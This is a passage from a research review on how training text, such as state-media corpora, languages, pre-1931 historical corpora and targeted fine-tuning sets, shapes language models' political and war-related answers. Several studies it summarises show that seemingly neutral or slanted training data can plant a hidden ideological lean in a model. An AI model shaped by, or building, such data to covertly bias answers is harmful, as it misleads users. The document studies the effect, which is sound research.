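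For a finished model, $a_i$ could include the preferences of the people who rated its answers. A base model has no raters, so its opinions must come from its training text or the wording of the questions. The text responsible may not argue for any policy. For example, thousands of neutral pages that use "protection" in a pleasant context might also make a model more likely to agree with a statement about environmental protection.

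A better test would compare models on an issue where their corpora differ, such as "open foreign policy". Support for it was about twice as strong in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 as in the Pile and RefinedWeb. Olmo 3's answers also supported it, while Pythia's score was near zero, between support and opposition, as one would expect if the corpus matters. However, Pythia's score may only reflect its trouble with answering, and Falcon 2's answers leaned towards support even though its corpus was one of the less supportive ones. Three models are also too few to settle the question.

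The study defines open foreign policy as support for international cooperation, trade, alliances and global institutions, so even a clear result on this issue would not show support for or opposition to military force. Calls for NATO to send troops to a threatened member and calls for more United Nations mediators could both count as support. An isolationist who opposes every foreign war would probably count as opposed. A corpus could therefore become more hawkish and more "open" at the same time.

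The label is also hard to apply. Two people who annotated 200 documents had a kappa of 0.54 on this issue, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa averaged 0.66 over all eight issues and was 0.89 for environmental protection. Relevant documents are scarce too. In RefinedWeb, 475 documents supported an open foreign policy and 307 opposed it, together making up 0.4% of the sample.

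Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on every issue, and post-training mostly strengthened those leanings. This seems to contradict Bladon and Bent, who found that most base models were close to neutral between countries. Both results could be right, because web writers may broadly agree that environmental protection is good but disagree about whether China or Japan is to blame for a collision at sea. A base model that had learned all of their views would be near neutral on the collision. It might stop being neutral if the prompt pointed to one group of writers, for example through the language of the question.

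### Chinese state media

Chinese state media is the best-documented case of one community's text in a training corpus. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 530,694 newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

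Their measure was the overlap in five-word sequences. If $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the number of times sequence $g$ occurs in two documents, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}}$$

The threshold for a match was a score of 0.2, which two documents get if each has 500 distinct sequences and they share 100. Of 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.3% and 24% matched.

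Cold War strategists might supply 1% of a corpus but 25% of the text a model draws on for a question about nuclear escalation. The figures for Chinese state media show that a gap of that size does occur, but it is less clear whether it occurs for nuclear strategy. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. American strategists fit this description less well, since they wrote in English and mostly argued with each other.

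Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so an audit that identifies communities by web address would miss most of these documents.

The team could test commercial models only indirectly, by giving five of them the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data included such text.

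The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. When language models judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. These models are all old now, but Waight and colleagues report that the pattern held when they repeated the test on models current in 2026.

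The choice of American models matters because a favourable answer from a Chinese model could be due to Chinese law rather than the training text. As *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains, Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models.

Another possibility is that ordinary Chinese writers are more positive about China than people writing in English are, even without state influence. To test this, the team studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where it was freest, they were about the same or slightly less favourable. Ordinary patriotism does not easily explain this pattern, because it exists in free countries too.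 A general tendency for some languages to be more positive does not easily explain it either, because the pattern disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China.

Countries without a free press also differ from other countries in many other ways, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own. They also ran a training experiment in which scripted news made a small model more favourable to the Chinese government. Together, the results make a strong case that a community's text can affect what models say about a government. However, the studies measured approval of leaders and institutions, not willingness to use force.

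### One war in 112 languages

The largest comparison of languages, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, concerns the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian claim. One pair attributes substantial responsibility for the war to NATO's expansion in one statement and to Russia's foreign policy in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated their agreement with all 20 statements ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

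The balance for a language is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. It was negative in all 112 languages, so the models leaned towards Ukraine everywhere. How far they leaned varied:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
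| Sango | −27.3 |

Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to support Ukraine less in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183). They also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 between score and aid across 41 donors).

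The 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is the most persuasive evidence. The languages are closely related and both have a great deal of text about the war, so poor translation or a lack of data is unlikely to explain it. The result for Sango, at the other extreme, is less persuasive. Sango is spoken mainly in the Central African Republic and has very little text online, so a model may misunderstand the statements. Suppose a model's average agreement is 20 with the pro-Russian statements and 70 with the pro-Ukrainian ones, for a balance of −50. If it misunderstood half of the statements and rated those 50, the balance would be −25 without any change of opinion.

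This could distort the map of countries. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning score in the study, −38.3, and Chupilkin notes its military ties with Russia. Its official languages are French and Sango. If its score is the average of the two, French must score about −49, close to the average country, and the country's position on the map would be entirely due to Sango. This objection applies less to the correlation with aid, because most donors are rich countries whose languages are well represented online.

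The balance also measures which side a model takes, not how hawkish it is. For example, a hawk and a supporter of Ukraine would both tend to agree with the pro-Ukrainian statement that Western military aid has improved the prospects for peace. Chupilkin also did not trace any narrative to training text.

### One nuclear decision in four languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the clearest effect of language on a decision to use force. Nine models each advised Alpha, an invented country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so Beta could not retaliate. The first nine rounds were fixed, and each model chose only the last move, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). The prompt included an instruction to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

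Touchent wrote three versions, in which Alpha was losing badly, tied, or winning so easily that a launch was unnecessary. Every model played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. These are some of the launch rates:

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
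| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. Like the English-language games described earlier, this one rewarded escalation, so the differences between languages are more informative than the launch rates. Language can make little difference when a model is almost certain to launch, which may be why Japanese hardly affected GPT-5.2. That doesn't explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash, which, when winning, launched in 79% of its English games and 85% of its Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched far more often in French and Portuguese than in English, so models were not always most aggressive in English.

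Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet in the version where Alpha was winning:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered much more than the language of the prompt. Translation is unlikely to explain the drop in the launch rate from 93% to 37%, because the English text stayed the same. But the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40% to 93% without any change of language. Because one added sentence can shift the rate by 53 points, it is an unreliable measure of any lasting disposition.

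Touchent attributes this to Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which dwells on their victims. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for things exposed to the atomic bombs, such as pianos and streetcars. In the version where Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones. Yet the word "Hiroshima" appeared in only one of 8,646 pieces of reasoning. Touchent concludes that the effect comes from register, the usual vocabulary and tone of a kind of writing, rather than from remembered facts.

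If this is right, history would be affecting the model through text, since most of that writing is a response to 1945. But the French results weaken this explanation, because Claude Sonnet's French answers used moral vocabulary even more often (93%), and France is a nuclear power that has never suffered a nuclear attack. Answering in a language other than English may be enough to produce moral language, at least in this model. Touchent also chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and did not examine any training corpus.

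### Register, translation and safety training

Differences between answers in different languages could come from the opinions in each language's text, but also from translation, register or post-training that worked better in some languages than in others. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects the training data, supported languages and moderation policies, which makes these causes hard to separate.

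Uneven safety training is a plausible explanation, because developers do much of this work in English. But the simplest version of that explanation predicts that models will be more aggressive in every other language. Touchent found the opposite in Japanese, and *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) found that some models became more aggressive in Turkish and others less. In that study, six models played a crisis over maritime territory modelled on the dispute between Turkey and Greece, ten times in English and ten times in Turkish. Another model scored their statements for threats and ultimatums on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4's average rose from 0.65 in English to 0.77 in Turkish. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.19 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.87 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

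Mehmetcik suggests that Gemini had better multilingual safety training, citing its high scores on Turkish-language tests. Those tests measure skill in Turkish, not safety training, so this explanation is close to a guess. The opinions in Turkish text don't explain the results well either. They should have made the country standing in for Turkey more threatening, but GPT-4o, which played that country, was the model that hardly changed. Each model played only one role, which limits what anyone can conclude. Llama 4 always represented Greece, so its harsher tone might reflect how Turkish writers portray Greece or how Llama 4 behaves in Turkish generally. Mehmetcik recommends rotating the roles.

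Base models avoid the problem of safety training because they haven't had any. Bladon and Bent's paper argues against the influence of pretraining data but contains a small piece of evidence for it. When they switched the prompt from English to Chinese, all seven base models favoured China more. Two of the seven results are hard to interpret, one because the model rarely gave a usable answer and the other because the model may already have had some post-training. The remaining five models shifted by 0.06 to 0.32 in log-odds, and even the largest shift multiplied the odds of favouring China by only about 1.4.

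Translation and style can explain a shift even in a true base model, where post-training cannot. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. A model that continues text in Xinhua's style may favour China because Xinhua does, even if most Chinese writing in its corpus is neutral. Translating the same scenarios in the style of a private diary or an online forum would show how much of the shift comes from the language and how much from Xinhua's style.

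## Models trained only on text from the past

A model trained only on text from a past period allows a much larger contrast in dates than models trained on single years of web crawls. If its training text stops at 1913, none of the writers knew how the First World War began or ended. Models trained on single crawl years differ in date by only about a decade, and every crawl also contains older pages. Asking a model the same question in several languages changes whose text it draws on, but not when people wrote it.

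In the formula from the first section, training only on text from before 1931 sets the weight $p(e \mid x)$ of every later period to zero. Telling a modern model to answer as a diplomat in 1913 changes the weights but doesn't set those of later periods to zero. Some of the text that best fits such a prompt comes from novels and textbooks about 1913 written much later.

In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. Hindsight can also influence answers that don't mention later events. A modern model playing a diplomat in July 1914 might advise caution without mentioning the trenches, because its training text associates that month with disaster.

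### talkie and its twin

The best-known model trained only on text from the past is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because American copyright on earlier works has expired.

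They also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two had similar scores on understanding language and working with numbers, so their basic abilities are probably close enough to compare their answers to simple questions about war. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, talkie-lm offers talkie as both a base model and a chat model, but the twin only as a base model, so a fair comparison would have to use the base models or give the twin the same post-training first.

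Several other teams have trained models this way:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on version |
| GPT-1914 | 0.77 billion | 26.5 billion tokens, English books | 1914 |
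| Wieszcz-XIX | 0.05 to 0.35 billion | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1918 |

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM. Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich, is named after Leopold von Ranke, who wanted historians to show the past as it actually was. The Polish models cost only about $104 to train. *Lüshi-1840*, from October 2026, extends the approach to Classical Chinese and, as its name suggests, uses text up to around the start of the First Opium War.

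All of these models are small by current standards. Even talkie's corpus is less than 5% of the amount of text Olmo 3 was trained on. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026 and think they can collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. A paper from September still used the April version and described it as one of the largest models of its kind.

### Whether a modern model can play the part

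There would be no need to train these models if a modern model could imitate a past writer perfectly. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this by giving GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and telling it to continue them in the same style. A classifier estimated a publication date for each continuation, and they compared the distribution of these dates with that for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help, while GPT-1914 scored 0.006.

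Fine-tuning, or further training, on about two thousand period passages brought GPT-4o-mini down to 0.002. Human readers were harder to fool. In another test, experts trying to pick a real passage from among three model answers chose correctly 56% of the time and chose a fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% each for random guessing. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text.

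*Chronologic*, a benchmark from a team that includes the same three researchers, has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question names a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. The benchmark can score a model by the probabilities the model assigns to several possible answers, or by the quality of an answer the model writes.

Under the first method, talkie scored higher than its twin. Its base model gave the authentic answer the highest probability in 39.5% of questions about missing phrases and sentences, compared with 18.2% for the twin. The figures were 24.9% and 13.6% on questions that call for a short passage in a given context, and 44.0% and 34.1% on knowledge and reasoning. Some of this advantage comes from style, since a model trained on modern text gives old-fashioned wording a low probability.

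The result reversed when the models wrote their own answers. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on the writing tasks and talkie's chat version scored 32.9, where an authentic passage would average 90. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of a requested date better than talkie did. Its answers seemed 4 years too modern on average, compared with 12.6 years for talkie's.

A modern model can't substitute for a period-limited one here, even if it writes such answers well. It can reason its way to a convincing editorial from 1884, but its underlying probabilities, which the training text directly shapes, are still those of a corpus from the 2020s. Recent models also tend to caricature the past. *Chronologic* found misplaced "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious female characters. A modern model playing a minister in 1914 could exaggerate his enthusiasm for war in the same way, and a researcher would then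 be measuring the modern stereotype of 1914.

### What the models have said about war and empire

The evidence of what these models say about war is mostly anecdotal, drawn from single conversations. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answer called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Because the answer was so mixed, another run could easily have called war likely.

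Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, less than nine months after the intended cutoff for talkie's training text. The model's apparent foresight may come from later text. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its corpus must include some text from after 1930. The model also produced an answer that called a second world war unlikely, which suggests that this later information doesn't appear in every answer.

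An online discussion, *On what data is it trained?*, quotes the Ranke-4B project's statement that its 1913 version names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions as the gravest dangers to peace. Newspapers of the time would lead one to expect such answers, but the example was chosen by the developers and comes with no count of how often the model gives them. A commenter objects that text up to 1913 could go back to Homer, so it is unclear why the model should represent the views of 1913. The objection has some force because the corpus of Luo and colleagues starts in 1700 and comes mostly from the nineteenth century, so their "1913" model may have learned more from writing about Napoleon than about the Balkan crises.

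None of these answers is hawkish or dovish. They say where the danger lies, not whether anyone should use force.

The evidence on empire is even more indirect. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that its models produce antisemitic statements, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that its model reproduces old views on ethnicity and social hierarchy. Models trained on British and American books from before 1931 would probably reproduce arguments for colonial rule too, but opponents of empire also published books. One *Chronologic* question is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The authentic answer, from a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, credits Indians themselves, while a wrong option, from an official British report of 1882, credits Macaulay. A model trained on both kinds of text has no single "view from the past", and its default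 answer would depend on which kind was more common.

### Moral judgements from 1930

There is better evidence that a period-limited model can disagree with a modern one about values. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants then predicted how their model would complete sentences that called for a moral judgement, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household.

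The experiment mainly measured the participants' beliefs. Beforehand, both groups thought people 100 years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. After participants talked with talkie, their average rating of people in the past fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with a drop from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

The models' own answers are more relevant to the influence of training text. The team sampled each model 25 times on each of 12 sentences and generally counted the side it took most often as its answer. The models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. The subjects included contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage, women in high political office and police permits for guns, but not war.

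The five-sixths figure doesn't apply to moral questions in general, because the team looked for contested subjects and picked some of them from questions on which public opinion had changed a great deal. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial samples, so the team restricted it to two choices. Because the two models differ in size and post-training as well as in the period of their training text, Yakura and colleagues recommend a closer comparison with talkie's web-trained twin.

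It is also unclear how well talkie represents the people of its time. Its answers agreed with the oldest available Gallup polls on only five of eight questions, and those polls date from 1936 or later.

Views on war may not show a similar split. Public opinion on contraception and interracial marriage changed over decades and mostly in one direction, but American magazine coverage of Vietnam went from strongly hawkish to dovish in less than four years. A corpus that ends in 1930 contains both the patriotic writing of 1914 and the revulsion that followed, which could partly cancel out, while a corpus that ends in 1913 contains neither. Comparing talkie with TypewriterLM could help reveal the effect of the First World War, though the models also differ in size and sources.

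### What differs besides the period

Even talkie and its twin differ in more than the dates of their text. Talkie learned from books, newspapers and court decisions, and the twin learned from web pages. If talkie favoured force more often, this could be because books about diplomacy discuss force differently from blogs. Comparing old print with the modern web also means comparing different communities of writers, because most people could not publish anything in 1913 and almost anyone with an internet connection can today. The twin's corpus may also contain some old text, because many websites host old books and speeches.

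The surviving record is selective as well. Digitised books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus, which Luo and colleagues describe as centred on the United States and Britain. *Wieszcz-XIX* consists mostly of periodicals but lacks the Polish National Library's collection, the best source for the press of the period. Russia, Prussia and Austria ruled Poland between them for nearly all the years *Wieszcz-XIX* covers, so Polish writing about empire may differ sharply from what a Harvard library collected. Göttlich and colleagues relay a warning that historical models may reproduce colonial hierarchies through what archives choose to preserve and digitise.

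Software had to convert scans of old pages into text and often misread them, which added errors that the twin's corpus mostly lacks. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional scans of old texts performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it has sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. In a hand-checked sample from *Wieszcz-XIX*, only 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible, but 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct.

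Scanning errors probably don't make a model more hawkish directly, but they can make its answers more random. In a choice between force and talks, randomness moves the rate of force towards 50%. On an escalation ladder like Payne's, where most options are not concessions, a model choosing at random could seem quite hawkish. GPT-4-Base's erratic moves in the 2024 wargame raised the same problem.

Old wording can change a model's accuracy even when the subject stays the same. Luo and colleagues used older prose to rewrite questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while that of TypewriterLM, a period-limited model, rose from 36% to 40%. A questionnaire about war in modern English would put a period-limited model at a disadvantage, so researchers should test both modern and older wording.

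#### Later facts in old corpora

Text from after the cutoff can enter a corpus through a wrong catalogue date or a modern introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues found that it can also enter when libraries date every volume of a journal by the year the series began. The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, so a much later volume passed their date filter, and an early version of their model with a 1913 cutoff could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

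Filtering by content is also difficult. Scanning software misread 1289 as 1989 in one Polish encyclopedia, and a genuine text from 1908 mentions a loan to be repaid by 1968. The Polish project removed what it could, but estimates that later text from its literary source still makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus. Even 0.04% of a corpus the size of talkie's would be about 100 million tokens. DGoettlich, apparently Daniel Göttlich, explains in a forum exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that the Ranke-4B team discards documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible.

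Luo and colleagues also tested how much knowledge the models show of events after their training cutoffs. They asked the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The chat version of talkie gave the correct year and further details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff. Even by a lenient standard, it showed some correct knowledge of only 0.9% of later events. The team warns that social values from after the cutoff would be harder to detect than facts.

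Leaked text is a more serious problem for studying foresight than for studying stance. A single sentence about Hiroshima can ruin a test of whether a model could anticipate nuclear weapons, but it probably has little effect on a general tendency. With the invented rates used earlier, 80% for old writers and 40% for recent ones, the predicted rate would be 78% instead of 80% if 5% of the relevant text in an old corpus were actually recent. Under these assumptions, leakage makes the difference between periods look slightly smaller than it is.

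#### A modern judge

Post-training could bring modern views back in. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on examples made from old etiquette books, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it towards the answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less faithful to the period. After post-training, an earlier version answered in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles.

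Claude might therefore have influenced the chat version's calm answer about a second world war. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by taking answers from texts published before 1914. Every word in an answer had to appear in the source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the", though Claude still helped write the first thousand questions. Fifteen of their example conversations use speeches from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, a period that includes the Crimean War.

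### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published comparison of talkie and its twin on questions about conflict. Their release makes one possible, and using the base models would avoid the influence of Claude's preferences. A researcher can measure how probable each model finds different continuations. Let $x$ be a description of a crisis, $a$ a forceful continuation such as "the fleet" and $b$ a peaceful one such as "an envoy". A suitable score is

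$$s = \ln\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(a \mid x_0)}{p(b \mid x_0)}$$

where $x_0$ is a neutral prompt. The second term corrects for how common the words are, which matters because writers before 1931 may simply have used "fleet" more often. If talkie finds "the fleet" four times as likely as "an envoy" in the crisis and twice as likely in the neutral prompt, its score is ln 2, or 0.69. If the twin finds it three times as likely in both, its score is zero. The test would need many crises and wordings, since any one pair of phrases could be unusual.

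A difference between the models would be hard to interpret because their training texts differ in type as well as period. Finding no difference might be more informative. If replacing the whole corpus barely changed the score, a few percent more or less Cold War writing would be less likely to matter, though opposing effects could have cancelled out.

The Ranke-4B family could provide a second test. Its versions have cutoffs before and after each world war, and their sources may differ from one another less than old books differ from web pages. The later text would still contain new events as well as new attitudes. To isolate the effect of the Second World War, Yakura and colleagues suggest continuing to train a 1930 model on text up to 1950, once with the war included and once without it. Nearly all writing from the war years and after refers to the war, so somebody would have to construct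 the version without it.

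## Experiments that change the training text

Nobody seems to have run the test that Yakura and colleagues suggest, which would continue training one model on two versions of history. But several teams have used the same method to study political opinions. They train copies of one model on different text, then give all the copies the same test. The copies start out identical, so any difference between them must come from the added text or from chance. This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation between existing corpora and models.

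### Partisan news and forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) reported an influential early experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of about the same size. Three collections came from news sites and three from Reddit, a large discussion site. Each source had a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centre collection, although the Reddit "centre" collection came from forums that weren't about politics.

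They scored the models with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people between −10 and 10 on an economic and a social scale. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote free responses, and another model classified them.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the clearest case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) on a 20-point scale. Most changes were far smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more text did not push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suspect that the leanings from a model's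 original pretraining are hard to change.

They also split all six collections at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump first became US president, and trained separate copies on the earlier and later text. This is the closest anyone has come to testing how period affects a model's opinions. In most cases, the later text left the model further from the political centre, which they interpret as a sign of growing polarisation. But they don't report matching the earlier and later text by subject, so changes in what people discussed, or in who was posting, could also explain the shift. The later text also didn't move all the models in the same direction. For example, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than on the earlier ones. Averaging over all the communities could hide most of such a change, just as averaging over the 1960s hides the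 difference between 1964 and 1968.

The questionnaire includes a statement about whether military action that defies international law is sometimes justified. But the score combines the answer with dozens of others, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about what a model says about war.

### Wikipedia or Grokipedia

A November 2026 experiment controlled for subject matter much more closely. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. They used only the 52,304 articles that they could match between the two encyclopedias.

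*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares matched articles from Grokipedia and Wikipedia. In one example, both report that a politician signed an Ohio law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans are further right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats are about the same.

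The team trained the smaller model on about 165 million tokens and the larger one on about 172 million, each in a single pass. It adjusted only a relatively small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power.

They then tested the models in debates. Each model first gave its view on one of the 62 Political Compass statements, and a simulated user then argued with it for five turns. Each user had one of five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, and users of every orientation argued both for and against every statement. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as government overreach. Other language models judged whether the tested model had adopted the user's argument, meaning it endorsed the argument without serious reservations.

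The main result is the left-right contrast, the probability of adopting a left-wing user's argument minus the probability of adopting a right-wing user's. The team adjusted it for the side the user was defending, the user's apparent expertise and several other things. In percentage points, the contrasts were:

| Version of the model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.2 | +14.3 |
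| After Wikipedia text | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| After Grokipedia text | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Grokipedia minus Wikipedia | −14.4 | −8.5 |

(The first column is off by 0.1 because of rounding.) The 95% intervals for the differences in the last row are −16.9 to −11.9 and −10.8 to −6.2, so both differences are clearly different from zero. The two Grokipedia contrasts are not clearly different from zero, so Grokipedia removed the models' preference for left-wing users but did not clearly reverse it.

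Compared with the original, the larger model's contrast fell by 14.2 points when trained on Grokipedia text and by 5.7 points when trained on Wikipedia text. Without the Wikipedia copies, the team would have overestimated the effect of choosing Grokipedia by about two thirds.

This experiment measures whose arguments a model adopts, rather than the positions it expresses on its own. A model could become more receptive to right-wing users' arguments without changing which statements it agrees with. It also wouldn't necessarily become more hawkish, since there are hawks on both the left and the right.

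The encyclopedias also differ in more than slant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites findings that Grokipedia's articles are significantly longer and use poorer sources, and a model wrote them, whereas people wrote Wikipedia's. The experiment therefore shows that swapping the encyclopedias affects the model, but not how much of the effect comes from politics. The team also used a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run, so their intervals reflect variation between questions and conversations but not between training runs. Similar results for two model sizes make a fluke less likely.

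### Two hundred questions about economics

Training text can also change a model's answers on subjects that the text never mentions. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers are dry and defensible and don't mention parties or politicians. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning answer favours including capital and wealth.

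Graham and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and tested them on about 500 prompts. Another model rated the political lean of every response from 0 to 1. On subjects other than economics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning answers moved the model an average of 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning answers moved it 0.168 to the left. Responses to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. Even training on a set of 62 practical business questions produced about three quarters of the effect.

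Training on the balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right. Either the answers weren't as balanced as intended, or GPT-4.1 started further left than a neutral economist. So researchers can't assume that a "neutral" corpus will leave a model's political leaning unchanged.

The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, a smaller open model, where the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the team mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, GPT-4.1 kept about half of its leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained statistically significant on only two of ten subjects.

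One response came close to the subject of political force. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model wrote that redistributing power typically requires "the credible threat or actuality of violence". But this prompt mostly tests whether a model can make an argument, and the study's two scales (left versus right and science versus pseudoscience) don't measure views on war.

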